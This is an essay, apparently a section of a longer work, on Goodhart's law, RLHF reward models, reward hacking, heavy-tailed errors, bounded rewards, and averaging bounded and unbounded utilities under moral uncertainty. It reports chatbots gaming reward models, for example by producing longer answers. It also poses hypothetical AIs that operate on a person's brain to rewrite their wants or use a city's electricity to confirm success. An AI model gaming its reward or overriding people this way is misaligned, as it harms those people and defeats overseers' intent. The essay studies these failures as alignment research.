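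Suppose an optimiser can choose among 1,000 familiar options and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. In both groups, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar options and 3 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the best-scoring familiar option scores 3.26 and has a true value of 3.23. The best-scoring unfamiliar option scores about 10.3 but has a true value of only 1.0, because nine tenths of its score is error. The optimiser almost always picks the unfamiliar option and, on average, gets less than a third of the value that the best-scoring familiar option would have given it.

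The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control, and researchers now call such failures Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four versions. In one, called extremal Goodhart, a proxy takes extreme values in situations very unlike those in which people observed its relationship to the goal.

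A fitted model can fail outside the observed range in two ways. It may be too simple, for example a straight line where the true curve bends only slightly over that range. Or the relationship itself may change, as when an instrument gives readings that are too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the problem to extrapolation and says that a system may behave well in the ordinary range and then change sharply, often with little warning.

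### Two goods and a budget

Suppose people care about two goods, in amounts a and b, with a true value of

(1 − exp(−a/10)) + (1 − exp(−b/10)).

Each good adds at most 1, so the total never exceeds 2. At first, each unit of either good adds about 0.1. Engineers who have seen judgements only about small amounts might therefore fit a linear function, 0.101a + 0.100b.

An optimiser dividing a fixed budget of units between the goods puts everything into a, because each unit of a always scores slightly more. But the best choice is to divide the budget equally.

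| Budget | Proxy score | True value of the choice | Best attainable value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.190 | 4.8 per cent |
| 20 | 2.02 | 0.865 | 1.264 | 32 per cent |
| 100 | 10.1 | 1.000 | 1.987 | 49.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 101 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 50 per cent |

The mistake loses about 5 per cent of the attainable value with a budget of 2, which people might not notice, but it loses half with a budget of 1,000. The small error in the slope determines where the budget goes, while the size of the loss depends on the missing curvature. If there were ten such goods instead of two, the loss would reach 90 per cent with a large enough budget.

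In this example, more resources never make things worse, but they soon stop helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The strong version would occur here if producing *a* also used up something that people value but the proxy leaves out, such as clean water.

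Bounding the proxy solves the problem only if the bound applies to each good. If the engineers had used the right shape but still overrated a by 1 per cent, as in 1.01 × (1 − exp(−a/10)) + (1 − exp(−b/10)), an optimiser with a budget of 1,000 would move only 0.05 units from b to a. If they had instead kept the linear function and bounded the total, as in 1 − exp(−(0.101a + 0.100b)), the optimiser would still put everything into a, because the bounded function ranks all divisions of the budget in the same order as the linear one.

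### How reward models get their scores

Engineers who train chatbots often fit the proxy to human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The engineers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the chatbot produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

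Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores imply a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 implies 73 per cent, and a gap of 4.6 implies 99 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

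If people prefer A in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2. If they prefer A in all 100, no finite gap fits best, because every increase brings the predicted probability closer to 1. Unanimity is common because RLHF datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair of answers. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) cite Azar and colleagues for this tendency of fitted probabilities to approach 1, and call it a common failure of these models.

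In practice, the gaps stay finite because engineers stop training and because one network has to score many answers. But the size of the gaps depends partly on when training stopped.

The scores also measure something different from the utilities discussed so far. A large gap in scores means that people reliably prefer A, not necessarily that A is much better. Nearly everyone would rather save 1,001 people than 1,000, and a billion than 1,000, so both gaps should be large. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles, and these comparisons don't involve gambles. A ceiling on a reward model's scores, or the lack of one, is therefore poor evidence about whether human values are bounded.

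Several methods keep the gaps finite. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 5, for instance, no answer can win more than 99.3 per cent of comparisons with another. Hong and colleagues instead penalise the model for moving away from an initial belief that treats every probability of preferring A as equally likely. After one comparison, a penalty weight of 1 gives a best-fitting probability of 2/3 and a gap of 0.7, while a weight of 0.1 gives 11/12 and a gap of 2.4.

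Neither method adds information about answers unlike those that people compared. Barla and colleagues describe a case in which one answer scores slightly higher than another but its score is much less certain. Ordinary RLHF picks the higher-scoring answer because it treats the scores as exact. Their own method trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which the models agree. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the resulting model competes with any behaviour that the data cover well, but the proof gives no assurance about behaviour that the data don't cover.

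### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting behaviour. If π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives output x, and π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL = Σ π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the starting model would rarely give. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

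In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They treat each score as the output's true value plus an error, and find that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some trained model can reach any average score while its KL divergence stays as close to zero as we like.

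The proof raises the probability of outputs that score above some threshold t to c/t, for a fixed number c. In the following example, c is 10 and the starting model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³:

| Threshold t | How often the new model exceeds it | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 15 | 0.0000004 |

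The model in the last row behaves almost exactly like the starting model, but an occasional output with an extremely high score raises its average score by 15. If true value is light-tailed, average true value can hardly rise when the divergence is this small. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the average score can be as high as we like while the outputs are no better than before training.

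With light-tailed scores, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the starting model's scores exceed t with probability exp(−t), raising the average by 10 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true values are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

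They then tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The scores looked mostly light-tailed on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts from a chatbot, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

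Strictly speaking, no such reward model can be heavy-tailed. It takes inputs of limited length, so it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a maximum score. Kwa and colleagues count scores as heavy-tailed if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. These reward models are already bounded in the strict sense, but a bound protects people only if it is low enough to affect the outputs that an optimiser finds.

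### What later work found about the tails

The reassuring measurements from 2024 now look less reliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable. Such estimates use only the most extreme scores in a sample, so they can depend heavily on where the researcher decides the tail begins.

A larger problem is that ordinary samples may not include the outputs that an optimiser would find. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small language model to find strings that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates, which can be nonsense. Under the KL penalty, high scores became more common than they would be under a normal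 distribution. The training score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model, used as a check, rose and then fell.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stretched a reward model's scores by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This is the reverse of imposing a bound, because it makes the scores heavy-tailed. The ranking of answers stayed the same, but further training on the stretched scores eventually made the answers worse according to a stronger reward model. This happened because training maximises an average, which a few huge scores can dominate.

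Zhang and colleagues had better results with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more severely. For the three models in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5, 18.4 and 25.3. The penalty therefore grows instead of shrinking as a model relies on rarer and more extreme scores. In their experiments, the check score rose and then levelled off under this penalty. The check was another reward model in each case, so it could share some of the first reward model's errors.

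**Picking the best of many answers.** Some systems leave the chatbot unchanged, generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as N grows if true value is bounded:

| Error in the score | True value of the selected answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Approaches the best possible value |
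| Laplace distribution (exponential tails) | Levels off below the best possible value |
| Heavy-tailed distribution | Falls back to the average of a random answer |
| Normal distribution, with larger errors for worse answers | Can fall below the average of a random answer |

The first three rows assume that errors are independent of true value. The last row drops that assumption, and light tails then give no protection. If bad answers have the most variable scores, the highest scores mostly belong to bad answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related in practice, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that too much optimisation made answers worse.

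Gui and colleagues then examined real answers and reward models. In 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model failed only when the researchers hid the question from it. In that case, the share of correct answers peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

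Bounding the score doesn't affect this method, because the system uses only the order of the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies rewards bounded between 0 and 1 and finds the tail just below 1, in how closely the rewards of the best answers approach that limit.

### Experiments with bounded rewards

Bounds can make a large difference when engineers train the chatbot itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards with diminishing returns among the remedies for reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what people wanted.

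Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of transforming the score in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Capping the score reduced reward hacking, and a lower cap worked better than a higher one. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of the new answer and applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The resulting reward rises quickly at first and levels off below 1. It equals the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

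They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions for chatbots, with another language model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | None | 0.1 per cent | 2,008 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 0 and 1 | 70.8 per cent | 1,207 |
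| Score rescaled by the lowest and highest so far | 0 and 1 | 67.0 per cent | 1,159 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6 per cent | 1,556 |
| Score clipped to a moving range | Limits that move | 0 per cent | 3,096 |

Training on the original score kept raising the model's score, but the judge almost never preferred its answers, which had grown to more than twice the starting model's average length of 899.

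Clipping, which limits each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, failed just as badly. As the chatbot learns to get higher scores, the average rises and so does the upper limit, so the chatbot can keep gaining by exploiting the reward model. Rescaling's limits also move, but it divides by the whole range of scores seen so far, so each further point is worth less as the range widens. Even fixed limits aren't always enough. When Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid that stayed nearly flat at first and then rose abruptly, reward hacking appeared later in training.

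Part of the benefit probably has nothing to do with human values. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, and bounding the rewards limits this instability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic because it compares several answers to the same prompt, and Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less there. They take this as evidence that a stable critic is an important source of the improvement.

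Results also varied between models. With PPO and a different dataset, training on the original score eventually reduced Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while the sigmoid version remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward. Fu and colleagues add that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version saved during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so engineers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

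These experiments give engineers a good reason to bound the reward in this kind of training. They are much weaker evidence that human values are bounded, because a bound can help simply by stabilising training and limiting the influence of large errors. Someone who thinks the value of saving lives has no limit could still choose a bounded reward for a chatbot.

### What a bound does not repair

A bounded proxy can still score a bad output above the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that maximising any proxy that does this can lead to reward hacking. If the bad output scores 0.99 and the best scores 0.98, a ceiling of 1 does not change which scores higher. Even a middling score for a bad output can slow training, because the system may stay near that output for a while before moving to a better one.

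A ceiling that suits one task may also be wrong for another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that the highest reward any output can achieve differs between prompts. If engineers set one target for every prompt, the system can't reach it legitimately on some of them, which encourages shortcuts. The paper proves that this can cause reward hacking on some prompts.

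A ceiling that is too low discards real value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares, where rare gains and losses can be huge. Suppose its reward is its profit, clipped to between −$1,000 and $1,000. It would then turn down a guaranteed gain of $900 for a trade with a 99 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million. That trade has an average clipped reward of 980, but it loses about $99,000 on average. In other settings clipping does little harm, and researchers who train systems to play Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

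The effect of a bound also depends on whether it applies to each outcome or to the average. Suppose engineers cap the average rise in score at 15. The third model in the earlier table gets the full reward by producing an extremely high score once in 100 million outputs. A higher average would add nothing, so the model can improve its total only by reducing its KL divergence, which brings it back towards its starting behaviour. Kwa and colleagues find that when errors are heavy-tailed, all nearly optimal models under such a bound are about as good as the starting model. If the engineers instead capped each output's score at 100, the third model's rare outputs would add at most 0.000001 to the average. A bounded utility function works in this second way, limiting the value of each outcome before averaging.

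A bound also does not give an optimiser a reason to stop. Suppose a system gets a score of 1 if it completes a task and 0 otherwise, and it is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If using all the electricity in a city to check further would make it 99.9 per cent sure, its expected score would rise by 0.009. It should therefore use the electricity, unless the proxy also counts the harm to the city. The same timidity makes a bounded agent refuse the devil's later tickets.

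### From chatbots to optimisers with greater reach

The experiments in this section used small models, usually with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the only outcomes were pieces of text. Other AI systems did most of the judging. Fu and colleagues also had two people check 200 comparisons, and the overall win rates based on their judgments were close to those from the automatic judge. An optimiser that controls factories or plans the settlement of other stars could reach outcomes that no person has compared and no judge could easily evaluate.

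*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes that the error in a proxy stays below some limit, which may increase with distance from the system's starting behaviour. The system can then gain no more from overrated behaviour than the limit at the greatest distance it can reach. If rewards are bounded, such a limit always exists, but it may be too loose to help. For example, when scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed 1, but that limit still allows the worst possible outcome to get the best possible score.

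Choosing from more answers can also improve results at first and worsen them later. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, heavy-tailed errors from four distributions made selection worse within 512 answers, as the theory predicts. With a fifth distribution, whose tail was also heavy but much thinner, results kept improving up to 512 because the decline would have started only with more answers.

Suppose a reward model is wrong only about the top millionth of answers. A system that picks the best of 64 answers has a 0.006 per cent chance of choosing one of these, so almost any test would miss the problem. The chance rises to 99.995 per cent if the system picks the best of 10 million.

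## When it is uncertain whether human values are bounded

A person can reasonably be unsure whether their values are bounded, and so can an engineer choosing a utility function for an AI system. One response is to give each candidate function a probability and take the weighted average, as people do with uncertain facts. But averaging lets an unbounded function control decisions about extreme cases, even if the person thinks that function is very probably wrong.

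### Averaging a bounded and an unbounded function

Suppose someone gives 1 per cent credence to u = x and 99 per cent to u = 1 − exp(−x). The average is

0.01x + 0.99 × (1 − exp(−x)).

The second term never exceeds 0.99, while the first, which is linear, passes 0.99 at x = 99 and keeps growing, so the average is unbounded. The linear term affects choices even before x = 99, because once x is above 4.6 it contributes more than half of what each further unit adds.

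Now offer this person a choice between x = 5 for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of a larger prize, with nothing otherwise. The table shows how large the prize must be for different levels of credence in the linear function:

| Credence in u = x | Smallest prize that justifies the gamble |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 5 million |
| 1 per cent | 103 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 quadrillion |
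| Zero | No prize is large enough |

The less credence a person gives to the view that human values are unbounded, the more Pascal's mugger has to promise to make paying him worthwhile. But if that credence is above zero, a large enough promise will still make paying worthwhile. A person who relies on bounded utility to refuse the mugger therefore has to be completely certain of the bound.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result for someone who is unsure which theory of value is true. They make three assumptions:

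- Each theory ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, using its own utility function.
- The person's own preferences over these prospects also follow expected utility.
- If every theory the person gives some credence to ranks A at least as high as B, the person does too. If one of those theories also ranks A strictly higher, the person strictly prefers A. (This is called the Pareto assumption.)

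A theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955 then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero. Harsanyi was writing about a social planner combining different people's preferences, but the mathematics is the same for theories. If one function in the sum has no upper bound, the sum has none either, so the person must be reckless.

One exception is that two theories with utilities u = x and u = −x cancel out if they get equal weight, so Beckstead and Thomas assume that utility doesn't fall without limit on any theory as the amount of the good increases. They also note that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the chances of the outcomes don't depend on which theory is true.

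Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to justify giving reckless theories no credence at all, because every alternative also has serious problems. Someone who accepts their assumptions should therefore be reckless even if that person thinks recklessness is almost certainly a mistake. They grant that one could reasonably take this as an objection to using expected utility to handle uncertainty about values.

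### Matching the scales

The average is unbounded whatever the weights are, but the weights determine how large x must be before this affects decisions. The functions u = x and u = x/1,000 represent the same preferences. If we use the second in the example above, the linear part outweighs the bounded part only when x passes 99,000, instead of 99. So before averaging, we have to decide how much a unit on one scale is worth on the other.

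Forethought illustrates the problem with three utilitarian views, each given a credence of one third. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view:

| Outcome | No bounds | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
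| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

On the average of the bounded and unbounded views, the guaranteed utopia is about as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. On the unbounded view alone, a 0.01 per cent chance of that future would be enough to match the utopia.

But we could treat the whole range, from the worst future to the best, as equally important on all three views, instead of the gap between extinction and the best future. This would greatly reduce the third view's influence on everything except the worst outcomes, because its range is about 5,000 times as long as the others.

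Another method compares the views in pairs. On the first and third views, bad things add up without limit, so the worst future is presumably equally bad on both. The second and third views have the same upper bound, so the best future is plausibly equally good on both. If both judgements are right, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others.

The choice of method can reverse a decision. Forethought compares a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of the utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction, with an ambitious option that has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia. If we use the values in the table for the best and worst futures, and rescale each average so that the best future is worth 1, the results are:

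| What the views agree on | Utopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.533 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best future | 0.400 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise judgements | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the same credences throughout, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction under the first method and ten times as good as the cautious option under the third.

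**Matching by variance.** A fourth method divides each view's values by their standard deviation over a fixed probability distribution of outcomes. Suppose the distribution gives extinction 49 per cent, the utopia 50 per cent and the best future 1 per cent. On the unbounded view, the first two are almost equal in value, so the standard deviation is only 0.10, compared with 0.40 on the bounded views. After division, the gap between extinction and the best future counts four times as much on the unbounded view as on the bounded ones. Forethought applied this method with its own choice of distribution and found the cautious option only slightly better than the ambitious one.

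Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that such methods make averaging insensitive to how much is at stake. If one theory's values are all a thousand times another's, dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical, so someone who moved from one theory to the other would have no reason to act differently.

Matching by range has a more obvious fault. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Matching by range keeps that future's value at 1, so everything else on the view shrinks by the same factor, including the value of saving a city. The unbounded view would then get less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions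 about cities. Forethought calls this absurd, and the objection seems decisive, because the discovery doesn't affect how plausible the view is or how much good anyone can do in a city.

A similar problem can arise if the range covers only the options available. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals have moral status:

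| Proposal | Value if animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three proposals, matching by range favours eradicating the disease. Adding the migraine research increases the range on the first view from 10 to 70 and makes the cash transfers the best choice, even though the research is not the best option on either view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that one can avoid this by ignoring options that are no better than some alternative on any view and worse on at least one.

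A simpler way to match the scales of functions fitted to ordinary human judgements is to make the functions agree on the cases that people judged. The linear and bounded functions for saving lives in the section on fitted functions already do this. But this method gives the linear function a lot of weight in large cases. Suppose a system gives 1 per cent credence to the linear function and 99 per cent to the function with a ceiling of a million, then compares saving a million lives for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of saving more. It takes the gamble when the possible number saved exceeds about 6.3 billion, although it is 99 per cent sure that no number would be large enough to justify the gamble.

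### A mugging inside value learning

An AI system that learns what someone wants from their behaviour also has to weigh several hypotheses about their values. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* describes the further danger that the system may be able to change the person. In Armstrong's model, the system explains behaviour by a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how they turn their wants into actions). More than one combination can fit the same behaviour. Someone who always loses at chess might be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

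Armstrong imagines that the system can perform brain surgery that makes the person behave however it chooses. It could select the reward that it would be able to satisfy to the greatest degree, then make the person act exactly like someone who wants that. Three hypotheses would fit the person's behaviour with and without the surgery:

- The person wants ordinary things, and the surgery overrides their wishes.
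- The person is always rational. They want ordinary things if left alone, but the new reward if they have the surgery.
- The surgery overrides the person's wishes but, by coincidence, makes them do exactly what they would have wanted after it.

The first is clearly right, but a system that never assigns a probability of zero will give the other two some small combined probability ε. Let V be the value the system can achieve if the person wants ordinary things, and Ω the value it can achieve after surgery under the new reward. Roughly, the system operates if

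ε × Ω > V.

If V is 100 and ε is one in a million, the system operates when Ω is above 100 million. Ω comes from the system's own list of possible rewards, so no mugger is needed to supply it.

The size of Ω therefore depends on which rewards the engineers allow. If every reward lies between 0 and 100, and the system can achieve 60 under the ordinary reward, it operates only if ε is above 60 per cent. Allowing even one unbounded reward can remove that protection.

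A reward may also have a high value because it is easy to satisfy. One example from the post's discussion is "the human doesn't eat". A modified person could satisfy this reward far more fully than anyone can satisfy a normal person's complicated wants. One reader objected that surgery costs more than the food it would save, but agreed that the mathematics doesn't depend on this example.

Armstrong suggests dividing each reward by the highest value the system could achieve under it, but isn't sure that this always works. If the system does the division only once, at the start, it can't adjust the scales as it learns what is possible. If it keeps updating the scales, its goals change over time, and it may make plans that it later doesn't carry out. Range matching has the same difficulties, but here they affect a system that acts on the result.

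### Limiting every function before averaging

If the trouble comes from one unbounded function, we could put a ceiling on every function before averaging. Baker considers a person who is almost certain of a moderate theory, on which A is worth 10 and B is worth 5. They give a credence of 1 in 100,000 to a theory on which A is worth 5 and B is worth a million. B has the higher average, at about 15 against 10. Baker then replaces each value x with

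100 × tanh(x/100),

which is close to x when x is small and never exceeds 100. B's million becomes 100, and A is now better, by 9.97 to 5.

This avoids Beckstead and Thomas's argument by giving up the Pareto assumption. Suppose that, on every theory, a sure outcome is worth 100, a prize is worth 1,000, and gambles are ranked by average value. An even chance of the prize is then worth 500, which is better than the sure outcome on every theory. The ceiling reduces the value of the sure outcome to 76 and that of the gamble to 50, so the person refuses the gamble even though it is better on every theory.

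The cap also hides large differences in what is at stake. In another of Baker's examples, one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49 per cent credence, and another is worth 10,000 on a theory with 51 per cent credence. Each is worth nothing on the other theory. The cap reduces both values to 100, so the second option wins, even though the first option's expected value is almost ten times as high without the cap.

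An average over infinitely many bounded utility functions can be unbounded. Suppose someone is certain that utility equals x up to some ceiling, but doesn't know where the ceiling is. They give a credence of 1/2 to a ceiling of 4, 1/4 to a ceiling of 16, 1/8 to a ceiling of 64, and so on. Their average utility is 94 at x = 1,024 and 3,070 at about a million, and it grows without limit. They are sure that their values are bounded, but they should still gamble as if their values were unbounded. To prevent this, all the functions must share a ceiling, or high ceilings must be improbable enough for the average ceiling to be finite.

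Baker also worries that a person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether to impose a ceiling and how high to set it. Averaging over the possible answers brings the unbounded function back. One could stop the regress by denying that any rule governs this kind of uncertainty. In an AI system, engineers could instead fix the ceiling permanently, but then the system could never learn that they had set it too low.

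Baker doubts that anyone can be certain that every serious theory is bounded, because total utilitarianism is a serious theory and has no bound. So we probably can't avoid these problems by ruling out unbounded theories.

### Acting on the most probable view

A person could instead follow whichever view they find most probable and ignore the rest. This requires no common scale for comparing the views, and a tiny credence in an unbounded utility function does not affect what the person chooses.

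But the result can depend on how finely one divides the views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent, so this person must act as an egoist. Likewise, if someone is 90 per cent sure that utility has a ceiling but divides that credence equally among ten possible heights, a 10 per cent credence in unbounded utility is enough to make them reckless.

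Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem. If all ten bounded functions rank refusing the mugger above paying, refusing has a 90 per cent chance of being right. But under both rules, the size of the stakes makes no difference. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that A is very slightly better than B, and 49 per cent sure that A is enormously worse, would still choose A.

### Bargaining between views

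Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead treat the views as parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. With two views, it selects the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences, u₁ and u₂ are the option's expected utilities on the two views, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities if the parties fail to agree. Multiplying all the utilities on one view by a thousand multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't depend on how the scales are matched.

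Suppose someone with 1 per cent credence in an unbounded view has to divide a budget between the long shots that view favours and the safe projects a bounded view favours. If utility on each view is proportional to the money spent on its favoured projects, and neither kind of project is funded without an agreement, Nash's bargaining solution gives 1 per cent of the budget to the long shots. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops another bargaining method to support the intuition that people should divide resources in proportion to their credences.

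Nash's solution also maximises the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Someone with 1 per cent credence in the unbounded view would therefore give up half the gain on the bounded view only if the gain on the unbounded view grew by a factor of 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. But if paying a mugger reduces the gain on the bounded view by only 0.1 per cent, a rise of about 10 per cent in the gain on the unbounded view is enough. Bargaining can thus protect most of a person's money while still allowing them to pay some muggers.

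The method has several other costs:

- **Failure to agree.** There is no fact about what would happen if two views held by one person failed to agree, yet the answer can decide the outcome. Suppose the person must choose between the two views' favoured options or a lottery between them. If giving in completely costs 1 unit on the bounded view and failing to agree costs 1,000 more, while failing to agree is no worse on the unbounded view than losing the argument, the option favoured by the 1 per cent view wins outright.
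- **Coin tosses.** In the budget example, giving everything to long shots with a probability of 1 per cent, and everything to safe projects otherwise, is exactly as good as dividing the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with a lottery.
- **Grouping decisions.** With equal credences, two views that disagree on two separate questions settle each by a coin toss. If the person considers both questions together, each view can prevail on the question where more is at stake for it. The right action then depends on which decisions one happens to consider together.

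Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better, though they think resistance to tiny probabilities of vast value is the strongest reason to disagree.

Newberry and Ord develop a related idea that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. This gives the majority a reason to compromise with small groups. If the delegates made no deals, someone with 1 per cent credence in a view that favours paying the mugger would pay 1 per cent of the time.

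Delegates could also trade influence in one possible universe for influence in another, as Wei Dai suggests in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. Suppose nobody knows whether the universe can support a vast number of lives or only a modest number. Delegates for an unbounded view care much more about the vast universe, so they would give up their votes in the modest one for a few extra votes in the vast one. Delegates for a view with a low ceiling care about both universes almost equally, so they would accept the trade. If the universe then turned out to be modest, the person should act on the bounded view alone.

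It is unclear whether people should honour a deal that no part of them actually made before they learned how large the universe is. But such a deal would at least avoid the absurd result of matching by range, in which discovering a larger universe gives the unbounded view less influence. Under the deal, that discovery would give it more.
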